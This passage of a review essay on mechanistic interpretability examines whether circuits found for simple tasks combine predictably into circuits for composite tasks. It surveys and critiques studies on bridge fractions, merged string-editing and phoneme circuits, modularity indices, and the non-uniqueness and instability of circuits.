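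The table shows how much reinforcement learning improved accuracy on composite tasks, and the size and bridge fraction of the joint circuits. The last column is a rough estimate of the bridge fraction that circuit size alone would produce. It assumes that each composite task has two atomic circuits, each as large as the joint circuit, and that all three are random selections of components. A component is then in neither atomic circuit with probability (1 − share of model)².

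| Variation | Supervised training | Gain in points | Share of model in joint circuit | Bridge fraction | Expected from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Curriculum | 24.6 | 0.514 | 0.343 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | Atomic only | At most 4.3 | 0.773 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | Composite only | 14.2 | 0.721 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| Extensive | Curriculum | 31.3 | 0.674 | 0.161 | 0.11 |
| Extensive | Atomic only | At most 5.6 | 0.776 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
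| Extensive | Composite only | 18.1 | 0.710 | 0.028 | 0.08 |

The two conditions with the largest gains also have the largest bridge fractions, which suggests that models get better at combining rules by adding components for that purpose. Sheng and Fu call this a directional pattern, not a measured effect, because it is based on only those two conditions. Of the two, the condition with the larger gain has the smaller bridge fraction. Models trained only on composite tasks also gained 14 and 18 points, despite bridge fractions below 0.03.

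Circuit size may explain much of the pattern. Each of these circuits contains between half and three quarters of the model, so the union of two leaves little out, and the rough estimate is also highest in the two curriculum conditions. The real atomic circuits may be smaller or larger than the estimate assumes. Even so, the higher bridge fractions could largely reflect more compact circuits in the curriculum models rather than special machinery for combining rules. Sheng and Fu extracted the joint circuits twice and found that their sizes differed by at most 0.010 of the model, but they point out that the two searches could still have found different components.

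### Removing the bridge components

Sheng and Fu also tested whether the composite tasks depend on the bridge components, by replacing those components' outputs with averages. The next table gives the results for a model trained using reinforcement learning with 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero. Accuracy is the proportion of 200 problems on which the model got every part of the command right. The last two columns compare equal numbers of bridge and non-bridge components that came from the same layers and had similar scores from the search. Each range covers three random selections.

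| Composite task | Intact | All bridge components removed | Some bridge components removed | As many others removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*p* and *q*) or *r* | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.965–0.970 | 0.010–0.085 |
| (*p* or *q*) and *r* | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.940–0.945 | 0.000–0.010 |
| (*p* and *q*) or (*r* and *s*) | 0.990 | 0.460 | 0.790–0.855 | 0.000 |
| (*p* and *q*) and *r* | 0.995 | 0.405 | 0.805–0.860 | 0.000 |
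| (*p* or *q*) or *r* | 0.975 | 0.295 | 0.840–0.920 | 0.000 |

Removing all the bridge components lowers accuracy on every composite task, and by more than half on three of them. Accuracy on the corresponding atomic tasks stays at 0.995 or above. Some composite tasks in this model therefore rely on components that the atomic circuits do not contain, which is the most important way premise 4 can fail.

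The search chose each atomic circuit so that the model would still answer correctly with everything outside that circuit ablated. The bridge components are all outside the atomic circuits, so removing them should do little harm to accuracy on atomic tasks. The drop in accuracy on composite tasks is therefore more informative than the preserved accuracy on atomic ones.

The last column shows that the composite tasks depend even more on components outside the bridge set. Removing those components also reduces accuracy on the atomic tasks, to between 0 and 0.41. The bridge components supplement these shared components but cannot replace them.

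The result is weaker in other models. Across four models and five composite tasks, removing the bridge components lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in 9 of the 20 cases. In one model with no weights fixed at zero, the bridge set for "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" had 53,950 components, about two thirds of those available to the search. All of them counted towards the bridge fraction, but removing them left accuracy unchanged at 0.535. A high bridge fraction therefore needs an ablation test before anyone treats it as evidence of new machinery.

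A separate control is hard to reconcile with the table. Sheng and Fu kept only the union of the matching atomic circuits and ablated everything else, including all the bridge components. In models with the same sparsity, this preserved 92 per cent of the correct predictions on composite tasks, whereas removing only the bridge components left an average accuracy of about 61 per cent. The control result is an average over three seeds and the table covers one, so the difference may come from the models or the scoring. Alternatively, other components may hurt performance once the bridge components are gone, as the heads outside the indirect object circuit did in GPT-2 small when researchers ablated the circuit.

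It's also unclear how far these results apply to combining rules in general. The models with reinforcement learning in the ablation test had narrower training than those in the table of bridge fractions, so the test does not show that bridge components caused the gains in the table's models. After the curriculum and reinforcement learning, the narrowly trained models solved 95.8 per cent of familiar problems, but only 0.4 per cent of problems that nested the rules more deeply. They may have learned five specific formats instead of how to combine rules, in which case some bridge components might only recognise a format.

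Another of Sheng and Fu's comparisons shows that a tie-breaking rule can create overlap. They listed the ten most important heads in a model with no weights fixed at zero and in one with 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero, and got an average Jaccard index of 0.666. But they ranked heads by how many selected connections passed through them, and many heads tied. The program broke ties by the order in which it stored the heads, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028. They were comparing two models, but a similar rule could also make a joint circuit resemble the union of its parts within one model.

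### Damage that spills over to other tasks

Researchers can remove the components for one task and measure how much worse the model does on other tasks, instead of comparing lists of components. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) does this to test whether a model uses the same components to recall a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when it answers an open question, fills in a blank, picks from several options or judges whether a statement is true.

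For each fact and each question format, they trained a mask to select a small set of attention heads and neurons. The set had to meet three conditions:

- Removing it makes the model lose the answer.
- Restoring its values recovers the answer when the prompt no longer names the subject ("France" becomes "xx").
- Neither change affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

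Their entanglement score for fact *f* in format *t* combines three measurements:

Ent(*f*, *t*) = ⅓ × [(1 − loss on the target) + average damage to other facts in format *t* + average damage to fact *f* in other formats]

The score is 0 if removing the set eliminates the target answer and damages nothing else. If removing it cuts accuracy by 70 per cent on the target, 2 per cent on other facts and 4 per cent on other formats, the score is (0.30 + 0.02 + 0.04) ÷ 3, or 0.12.

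Across 15 combinations of models and sets of facts, the score averaged 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for formats in which it chooses or judges one. Judging statements had the highest average, 0.25. However, a score can be high even if no damage spreads. If the target loses only 40 per cent of its accuracy and nothing else is affected, the score is 0.20. Elhelo and colleagues count incomplete suppression of the target in the score because the penalty for collateral damage can stop a mask from suppressing its target fully. But backup components could also keep the target's accuracy up, and the score does not distinguish between the two explanations.

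The score measures how well one can isolate a fact in one format, so it also differs from a bridge fraction, which measures how a joint circuit differs from a union. The training rewards separation, and each new mask for a fact excludes the components that earlier masks selected, so the masks cannot overlap. Elhelo and colleagues also found almost no overlap when they dropped this rule. They acknowledge that other components may also contribute to recalling the fact.

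Even so, one of their formats, the two-step question, bears directly on premise 4. An example is asking for the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis. The model has to identify the country as Egypt and then recall its capital, so the question combines two facts that the model could also recall separately. Facts used in the second step had the lowest entanglement score of any format, 0.08. Elhelo and colleagues could therefore find components that matter to a fact when it is the second step but hardly matter when a question asks for it directly. The union of circuits found using only direct questions might omit these components.

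The model's answers also show an interaction between facts and formats. If some facts were simply better known and some formats simply easier, the log-probability of the right answer would be the sum of a fact effect and a format effect. For two facts and two formats, the departure from this is

log *p*(*f*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>1</sub>) − log *p*(*f*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>) − log *p*(*f*<sub>2</sub>, *t*<sub>1</sub>) + log *p*(*f*<sub>2</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>)

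which has the same form as INT. In the final version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, such departures explain 23 per cent of the variation. This rules out a purely additive account of what the model knows, but it does not show which components are responsible.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it seems to draw on components from several formats. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B by removing the components for a format other than the question's. For each fact, they chose the format whose removal did the most damage. Accuracy fell by at most 8 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 11 to 31 per cent when it reasoned first. This suggests that longer answers reuse parts found in separate tasks, as premise 4 would predict. Both losses overstate the typical effect, because they reflect the worst case for each fact.

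## Whether merged circuits can do the combined task

A more direct test of premise 4 is to merge the atomic circuits, ablate the rest of the model, and measure how well the merged circuit does the combined task. If it does well, the atomic circuits contain enough to do the task. Otherwise, either something is missing or the circuits disrupt each other when they run together.

This test can give a different result from comparing the circuits' components. Mondorf and colleagues found that the circuits for three tasks (reversing a string, swapping its ends, and moving its first symbol to the end) overlapped more than most pairs but did poorly on one another's tasks. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that a circuit is rarely worth finding unless it can do its task with everything else set to zero. On the indirect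 object task, the connections that ACDC selected scored 51.6 per cent under this condition, where guessing between the two names would score 50. Yu and colleagues' own method, DiscoGP, found a circuit that scored 100 per cent with about 2 per cent of the model's weights and connections.

A merged circuit that succeeds at the combined task shows one way the model's components can do it, but the intact model may do it differently.

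### String-editing circuits

Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to follow ten string-editing instructions, both singly and nested inside one another. Four of the instructions join two strings or delete one of them. The other six act on a single string:

| Instruction | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
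| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

Training a mask over the individual outputs of the attention and MLP blocks produced a circuit for each instruction. The training rewarded agreement with the full model and penalised larger circuits. Components outside the circuit were fixed at their average values over prompts with that instruction. All six single-string circuits reproduced the model's outputs closely, scoring above 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical.

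To merge two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues let every component in either circuit keep its real value. All other components still need replacement values, and these come from the first circuit's task:

value of a component = its real value, if it is in circuit 1 or circuit 2

value of a component = its average on task 1, otherwise

The order therefore matters. If a component outside both circuits averages 3 on repeat prompts and 1 on reverse prompts, it is fixed at 3 when repeat comes first and at 1 when reverse does. These averages probably encode which instruction to follow. The search for each circuit used that task's averages, so the second circuit has to run with averages it was not selected for. Zero ablation would remove the asymmetry, but it produced less faithful circuits in this model.

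The table shows the percentage of strings that each circuit got exactly right.

| First circuit | Second circuit | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat | reverse | echo | 6 | 0 | 78 |
| repeat | reverse | copy | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| swap | reverse | reverse | 27 | 96 | 45 |
| swap | repeat | reverse | 27 | 12 | 56 |
| swap | repeat | swap | 94 | 21 | 84 |
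| swap | repeat | repeat | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| reverse | echo | reverse | 96 | 1 | 80 |
| reverse | echo | echo | 0 | 93 | 6 |
| shift | echo | shift | 95 | 0 | 56 |
| shift | echo | echo | 0 | 93 | 46 |

The most striking result is the merged circuit's 78 per cent on echo, which Mondorf and colleagues present as a new ability that emerges from combining two circuits, and as a sign of some modularity. But echo adds one symbol to A B C D, and no sequence of repeats and reversals can do that, because repeating doubles a string's length and reversing preserves it. Someone who understood both circuits would have had no reason to expect the merged one to echo, so the result is closer to a counterexample to premise 4 than to support for it.

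A simpler explanation may be that merging gives more components their real values, and these happen to include enough of the echo mechanism. The intact model can already echo, and the word "echo" is in the prompt. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that merging shifts the first circuit's activations towards a region where the model can do the task, which is compatible with this explanation. Adding the same number of random components to the repeat circuit instead would show whether the reverse circuit contributes anything specific.

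When one of the two circuits can already do the task, the merged circuit usually scores between them. Sometimes it fails completely, as the merged swap and repeat circuit does on the repeat task. In each of the last three pairs, the first circuit keeps more of its accuracy than the second, as one would expect if the wrong averages reduce the second circuit's accuracy. Running the same pairs in the opposite order would test this explanation.

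The shift circuit's score falls from 95 to 56 per cent only because the echo circuit's components regain their real values. The wrong averages cannot explain this drop, because the shift circuit's replacement values do not change. The echo components also have their real values in the intact model, which scores 99 per cent on shift. Other components must therefore offset the harm from the echo components, and neither circuit includes enough of them.

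Mondorf and colleagues scored the merged circuits on one kind of instruction at a time, although the model had also learned nested instructions. Running the merged repeat and reverse circuits on "reverse repeat A B" would directly test premise 4. The closest existing test is Sheng and Fu's on Lean proofs, where the union of the atomic circuits preserved most of the correct predictions.

### Merging 39 phoneme circuits

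Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, merged many more circuits and used them for a task that no single circuit could do. They used DiscoGP to find 39 circuits in HuBERT, a transformer that turns recorded speech into vectors. There was one circuit for each of 15 English vowels and 24 consonants, and each circuit detects whether its sound is present in a recording. The recordings were 10,329 syllables from 20 speakers, and each syllable had one consonant and one vowel, in either order.

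The program classifies a vowel by running the vowel detectors and choosing the one whose confidence exceeds its threshold by the most. Wei and colleagues merged pairs of vowel circuits by keeping every weight and connection found in either one. The merged circuits performed much worse than the same circuits run separately, and Wei and colleagues identify two causes.

- Density domination: some circuits keep 2 to 3 per cent of the weights in the model and others 15 to 20 per cent, so the merged circuit behaves like the denser one.
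- Interference: a weight that one circuit needs can harm another.

They correct density domination by multiplying each circuit's contribution to a weight matrix by a factor:

factor = geometric mean of all the circuits' densities ÷ this circuit's density

If two circuits keep 2 and 18 per cent of a matrix, the geometric mean is √(2 × 18), or 6 per cent. Dividing that mean by each circuit's percentage gives a factor of 3 for the sparse circuit and 1/3 for the dense one.

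To limit interference, the program tries merging each matrix of weights and connections in order. It accepts a merge only if every detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed sounds and false alarms, stays within 0.02 of that detector's score when run separately. Otherwise the circuits keep their own versions of that matrix.

With more than two circuits, the order of merging also matters. The program can add circuits one at a time, or it can merge them in pairs, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on. The second method stores the result as a tree, so if a matrix cannot be merged across a large group, smaller groups that already share it keep sharing it. It also needs fewer evaluations. For 16 circuits with 193 matrices each, it takes 193 × 16 × 4, or about 12,000, compared with about 26,000 when adding one circuit at a time.

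| Vowel circuits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Run separately | 82.3% |
| Merged one at a time | 77.9% |
| Merged in a balanced tree | 81.8% |
| Merged with the most similar circuits first | 82.2% |

Wei and colleagues list 86.4 per cent for the full HuBERT model, which matches the training accuracy in an earlier study by the same researchers, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026). The test accuracy in that study was 79.8 per cent, below that of the separate circuits. The comparison with 86.4 per cent may therefore not show that the circuits lose some of the model's ability.

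To transcribe whole syllables, another circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The merged consonant and vowel detectors then identify the two sounds, and the program puts them into a fixed template. This method transcribes 64.8 per cent of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0 per cent when all the circuits run separately.

### Whether a corrected merge counts as composition

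The two corrections have different implications for premise 4. The density factor is a manageable rule of combination, since it can be calculated with a short formula from properties of the separate circuits. But it changes the model, because a weight multiplied by 3 is no longer HuBERT's weight. The correction for interference is not a rule that predicts how circuits combine, because the program has to run the merged circuits to find which matrices they can share. Nobody could have worked out the result by studying the circuits separately.

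The procedure also makes any loss of accuracy likely to be small, because if no matrix could be merged, the program would keep all of them separate and score 66.0 per cent. How much the circuits can share is therefore a better measure of composability. At least some phonemes share 99.5 per cent of the matrices, but all of them share only 30.3 per cent. For the other 69.7 per cent, the program looks up a version that depends on which phoneme it is testing for, so it is closer to a compact collection of detectors than to a single circuit that recognises syllables.

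Wei and colleagues succeeded in reusing circuits for a new task, but the task requires little interaction between its parts. The vowel can be identified without knowing the consonant, and a gate and a template outside the merged detectors combine the results. The scores were 82.3 per cent on vowels and 66.0 per cent on syllables. If the errors are independent, the score for getting both the consonant and the order right would be about 80 per cent, so the syllable score may be little more than a product of separate scores. A problem such as (61 − 45) × 45 is harder because the multiplication needs the result of the subtraction.

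It is also uncertain how much of each detector was in HuBERT before the search. In the earlier study, a single circuit that classified all 15 vowels scored 89.2 per cent, almost 10 points more than the full model. The same search on a HuBERT with random weights found a circuit that scored 77.3 per cent, although guessing would score about 7. The gap between the two circuits is evidence that training put something useful into the model, as the researchers conclude. But choosing which weights to keep is also a kind of training, and it can create an ability that the network did not have. A merged circuit may therefore work partly because of the search, and only partly because of what HuBERT had already learned.

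### The Compositional Modularity Index

One can also look inside a model for signs that it will handle new combinations, instead of building merged circuits. *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) introduces the Compositional Modularity Index (CMI), which uses activation patching to estimate how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes.

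Consider a model that translates commands into actions. Replacing "jump" with "walk" changes its representation of "jump twice", and also its representation of "jump left". If *r* is the representation, a simple measure of inconsistency is

[*r*(walk twice) − *r*(jump twice)] − [*r*(walk left) − *r*(jump left)]

This has the same form as INT, with two parts of the input in place of a component and the rest of the model. If it is zero, the verb's effect does not depend on the word that follows it. A network that is modular in this sense should give small values for most such comparisons.

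Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove that if a model's CMI on the training data is at least *M*<sub>0</sub>, then

gap on new combinations ≤ ordinary gap + *C* × (1 − *M*<sub>0</sub>) + statistical terms

A gap here is how much worse the model does on new examples than on its training data, and it is "ordinary" when both come from the same distribution. The bound is tight up to a constant factor, so nobody can improve it by more than that factor without further assumptions. How useful it is depends on *C*. With a CMI of 0.9, the extra loss is at most 10 percentage points if *C* is 1, but at most 100 points if *C* is 10, which doesn't rule out any amount of extra loss.

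The result covers only new combinations of parts the model has already seen, so it does not cover a verb that never occurred in training. The researcher must also know how to divide the input into parts, which is easy for artificial commands and much harder for ordinary text. Any such bound has to assume some link between old and new combinations, because a network that responds consistently throughout the training data could still do anything on a combination outside it. This assumption is a version of premise 6, and an explanation of the circuit would need it too.

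Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested the index on four kinds of transformer, including a standard one and one designed to be modular, using the benchmarks SCAN and COGS. In SCAN, a model translates short commands, and certain combinations are left out of training. In COGS, a model produces the logical form of an English sentence. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) gives the example of the noun "hedgehog", which appears only as a subject in the COGS training sentences so that a test can use it in another role.

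CMI correlated strongly with accuracy on the new combinations (*r* = 0.94, *p* < 10<sup>−6</sup>). It also rose earlier in training in the more modular designs. But four architectures and two benchmarks make only eight pairs, which would give a *p* of about 0.0005 for a correlation of 0.94. A *p* below 10<sup>−6</sup> requires at least 14 points, so some points must share both an architecture and a benchmark and are probably not fully independent. The correlation could also reflect differences between the designs that affect CMI and accuracy separately.

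Comparisons within a single model are less open to that objection. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) trained models on between 4 and 80 per cent of SCAN's distinct commands, keeping the number of training examples at 100,000. Each model was more likely to fail on combinations whose features had more overlapping representations. Measuring this overlap ranks combinations by difficulty before anyone runs the model on them, which is the kind of prediction from parts that premise 4 calls for. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) proposes another internal measure for SCAN-style tasks, based on how far a phrase's representation departs from what a fixed rule for combining the representations of its parts would give.

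None of these measures identifies the combining mechanism, and good performance on new combinations does not guarantee that the mechanism is compositional. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) found a part of a transformer that generalised much better than the whole model but still relied partly on a non-compositional method.

### A circuit that does the combining

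In at least one small model, researchers have found the combining step and explained it. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a transformer with two encoder layers, which read the prompt, and two decoder layers, which write the answer. Each prompt defines a few symbols and functions by example, then asks the model to apply a function to new symbols. One prompt contains these definitions:

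- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

The question is A S B. In the example, the function S outputs the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The model got 94 per cent of 2,000 new prompts right. It does this in three steps:

1. Unbind. In the example, each colour to the right of the equals sign attends to its symbol on the left and picks up that symbol's position. "Pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third".
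2. Rebind. Each colour picks up the position of its symbol in the question, so red becomes "first" and blue becomes "third".
3. Produce. A decoder head reads the positions from the first step in order. For each one, an output head attends to the colour with the matching position from the second step and writes it.

Tang and colleagues tested this account by exchanging the positions of A and B in the second step only. The output head's attention moved to the other colour, as predicted, but shuffling positions at random had no such systematic effect. Accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent. Two other heads also write colours to the output, so the answer did not always change. Removing any single head had little effect on performance, so the circuit is a minimal version of a more redundant mechanism.

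The same heads apply every function. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the function from the model's internal vectors, and the probes did no better than chance. The model represents the function only as a list of positions, spread over the colours in the example. Circuits for two different functions would therefore have the same components, and merging them would add nothing. Comparing components would give a bridge fraction of 0 but would not show how the model applies a function to new symbols.

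The circuit also depends on a strong interaction. The output head compares a position from the first step with a position from the second, and neither one determines the answer alone. But the interaction follows a simple rule that covers a whole family of functions. The model writes the colour whose position in the question matches the position that the function calls for.

The circuit has a narrow scope. Moving the function symbol from the middle to the front, so that "A S B" becomes "S A B", reduces the model's accuracy to chance. The prompts apply one function at a time, so the circuit does not explain how a model would feed one function's output into another. The functions are also limited. With two arguments and an output of two to five colours, there are only 2² + 2³ + 2⁴ + 2⁵ = 60 possible patterns, and the 10,000 training prompts must have included practically all of them. The test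 prompts were new mainly in how they combined patterns, symbols and colours. However, Tang and colleagues found the same kinds of head in a second model with three encoder and three decoder layers, trained on functions with up to five arguments.

Mechanisms for combining facts may be similarly narrow. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that had "grokked", meaning they began to generalise long after fitting their training data. They found that even a mature circuit for combining facts had only limited success with newly added knowledge.

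## Circuits that are shared between tasks or are not unique

Union circuits and bridge fractions make sense only if each task has a definite circuit of its own. Premise 5 depends on this assumption, which can fail in three ways.

- Lack of specificity: the same components serve many unrelated tasks. This can keep the bridge fraction low even if the tasks do not combine predictably.
- Non-uniqueness: several different circuits reproduce one behaviour equally well. Suppose task A has circuits A1 and A2, task B has B1 and B2, and no two of these share a component. If the joint circuit consists of A1 and B1, its bridge fraction is 0 relative to the union of A1 and B1, but 1 relative to the union of A2 and B2.
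- Instability: repeating a search on the same task gives a different circuit, which raises the bridge fraction.

Stability does not guarantee uniqueness. A search that always returned A1 would be perfectly stable, but its user would never learn about A2.

### Components that every task needs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests specificity in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the experimenters scored every component and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consists of the components that they kept for at least half of its prompts. They then set circuits to zero and calculated

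specificity gap = accuracy a task loses without its own circuit − average accuracy it loses without another task's circuit

They also measured consistency, the share of each prompt's top components that belong to the task's circuit. The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

| Units | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
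| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text.

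The number of MLP blocks makes some of this overlap unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10 per cent is 23 components, and EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks in the Gemma models. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 20. Removing that many blocks would probably ruin the model's performance on every task, so the small gap does not show that the tasks rely on the same computation. Each block also has thousands of neurons, and two tasks may use different ones.

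The neuron results support this explanation. Neuron circuits overlap substantially only between the easy and hard science questions, and removing one usually harms performance on its own task far more than on others. The exception is the indirect object task, where removing the neuron circuit leaves the model's accuracy unchanged.

Finer units therefore restore some specificity but make circuits much less consistent. A neuron circuit typically covers only about 4 per cent of the neurons that matter most for a given prompt, so a union of such circuits leaves out most of what the model uses on that prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

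Tasks may also share components because the model reuses general operations, such as retrieving something from earlier in the prompt. The shared components would then be real parts of the model, but they would belong to an operation rather than to a particular task. A researcher could explain each operation once and then describe how different tasks use it. Overlap alone does not show whether shared components perform such an operation or are merely needed for the model to work at all.

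### Searches that return different circuits

The choice of scoring method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56.

Some of the instability comes from the model's behaviour and not from the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on indirect object prompts, and found that it varied greatly from prompt to prompt. A new sample of prompts therefore gives different averages, and when a cutoff is applied, small differences in the averages can produce different circuits. Gradient approximations add error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend rerunning each search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits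 vary.

A better approximation helps. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in steps, then multiplies a connection's total change by the average gradient. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the change in each step by the gradient at that step and add the results. Suppose a connection's value rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and doesn't change in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output rises by 2. EAP-IG scores the connection 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, while the new method scores it 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped at least about as much as those from EAP-IG.

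The circuit found for a task can change when the prompts are reworded, even with better scoring. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that nobody can find a complete circuit for a task because nobody can try every template. If they are right, the circuit for an "atomic" task is a union of several circuits. But two circuits with little overlap may still work in the same way.

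### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In its main task, models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words. The words came from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common in the training data, and there was also a mixed control condition. With three samples per condition and five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the study used ACDC to extract 75 circuits.

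In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of only 0.366, but circuits from two samples of the same band reached only 0.385. Almost all of the apparent difference between bands therefore came from instability between samples. In the four larger models, circuits were only 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

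A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue indicated whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The same procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

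However, the circuits for word frequency are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

The paper's most prominent result should also be interpreted cautiously. Adding "band-specific" connections to the core shared by all five conditions helped other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as the band the connections came from. But in every model, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, to two decimal places, which suggests that the researchers added all the connections outside the core, including many that several bands share. The accuracy of whole circuits on other bands is better evidence that the circuits carry out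 one algorithm.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can count every circuit that works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each circuit, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such labelings on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in total.

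They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. An assignment of neurons to steps passed if changing those neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 assignments that passed, with at least one for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on this causal test did not identify the algorithm.

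The number of explanations grew quickly with the width of the hidden layers. With two neurons per layer, the median was 38 when starting from circuits and 8 when starting from algorithms. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These counts can include near-duplicates, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Different algorithms for the same network are a more serious problem.

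It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which have far more components but also perform far more tasks. In networks trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates increased from one to four. Training on more tasks may therefore leave fewer alternative explanations.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits in a language model. They used DiscoGP to train a mask over the connections in GPT-2 small, with everything outside the mask set to zero. After finding one circuit for indirect objects, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

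overlap penalty = sum of the probabilities of keeping each connection in the earlier circuit ÷ number of connections in the model

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.041. The model has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.05 and 0.11, and the circuits were more than 91 per cent accurate.

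When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, which they present as evidence against a common core. But these connections do look like a core, at least for the task as a whole, because they were over 90 per cent accurate on their own, and 20 random sets the size of these circuits would almost certainly have no connection in common. When Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, however, they found accurate circuits that avoided the three most important of these connections.

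Those three connections, which are 86.7 per cent accurate alone, show why a circuit that works may not be the one the model uses. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the right name's score in the intact model. One likely explanation is that zeroing the head's other inputs makes it attend equally to every word. It would then lower each name's score according to how often the name occurs, so "John" would lose more than "Mary" and the circuit would get the right answer.

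Removing either of the two nearly separate circuits leaves more than 90 per cent of the other in place, but the model's accuracy falls to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. So either the remaining circuit depends on the few connections the two share, or the rest of the model interferes with it. Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active during normal operation and so are not backups, but the fact that each circuit works with everything else set to zero does not show this.

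The standard for success also affects how many circuits qualify. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another way to train a mask, to compare circuits that only had to produce the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible token. The least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.064 under the looser standard and 0.340 under the stricter one.

### Redundancy as an explanation

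If two components can do the same job, a search for the smallest working circuit should keep only one of them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* states that the smallest faithful circuit needs every connection into an AND or ADDER gate, but only one connection into each OR gate. A mechanism with ten two-input OR gates therefore has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, equally small circuits. The search may return a different one depending on the order in which it tests connections or on its random starting values.

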